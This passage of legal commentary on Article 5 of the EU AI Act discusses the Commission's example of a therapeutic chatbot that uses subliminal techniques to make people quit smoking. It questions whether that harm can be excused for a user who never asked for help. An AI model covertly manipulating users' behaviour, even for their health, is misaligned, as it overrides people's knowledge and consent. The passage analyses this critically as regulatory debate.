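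In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely, because the long-term benefit to their health outweighs the temporary discomfort. That reasoning is close to the long-run criterion, and people who asked for help to quit would probably accept it. But a contented smoker who used the chatbot for some other purpose could object that it had changed her habits without her knowledge. She might have a claim under other laws, but under Article 5 her improved health would weigh against a finding of significant harm.
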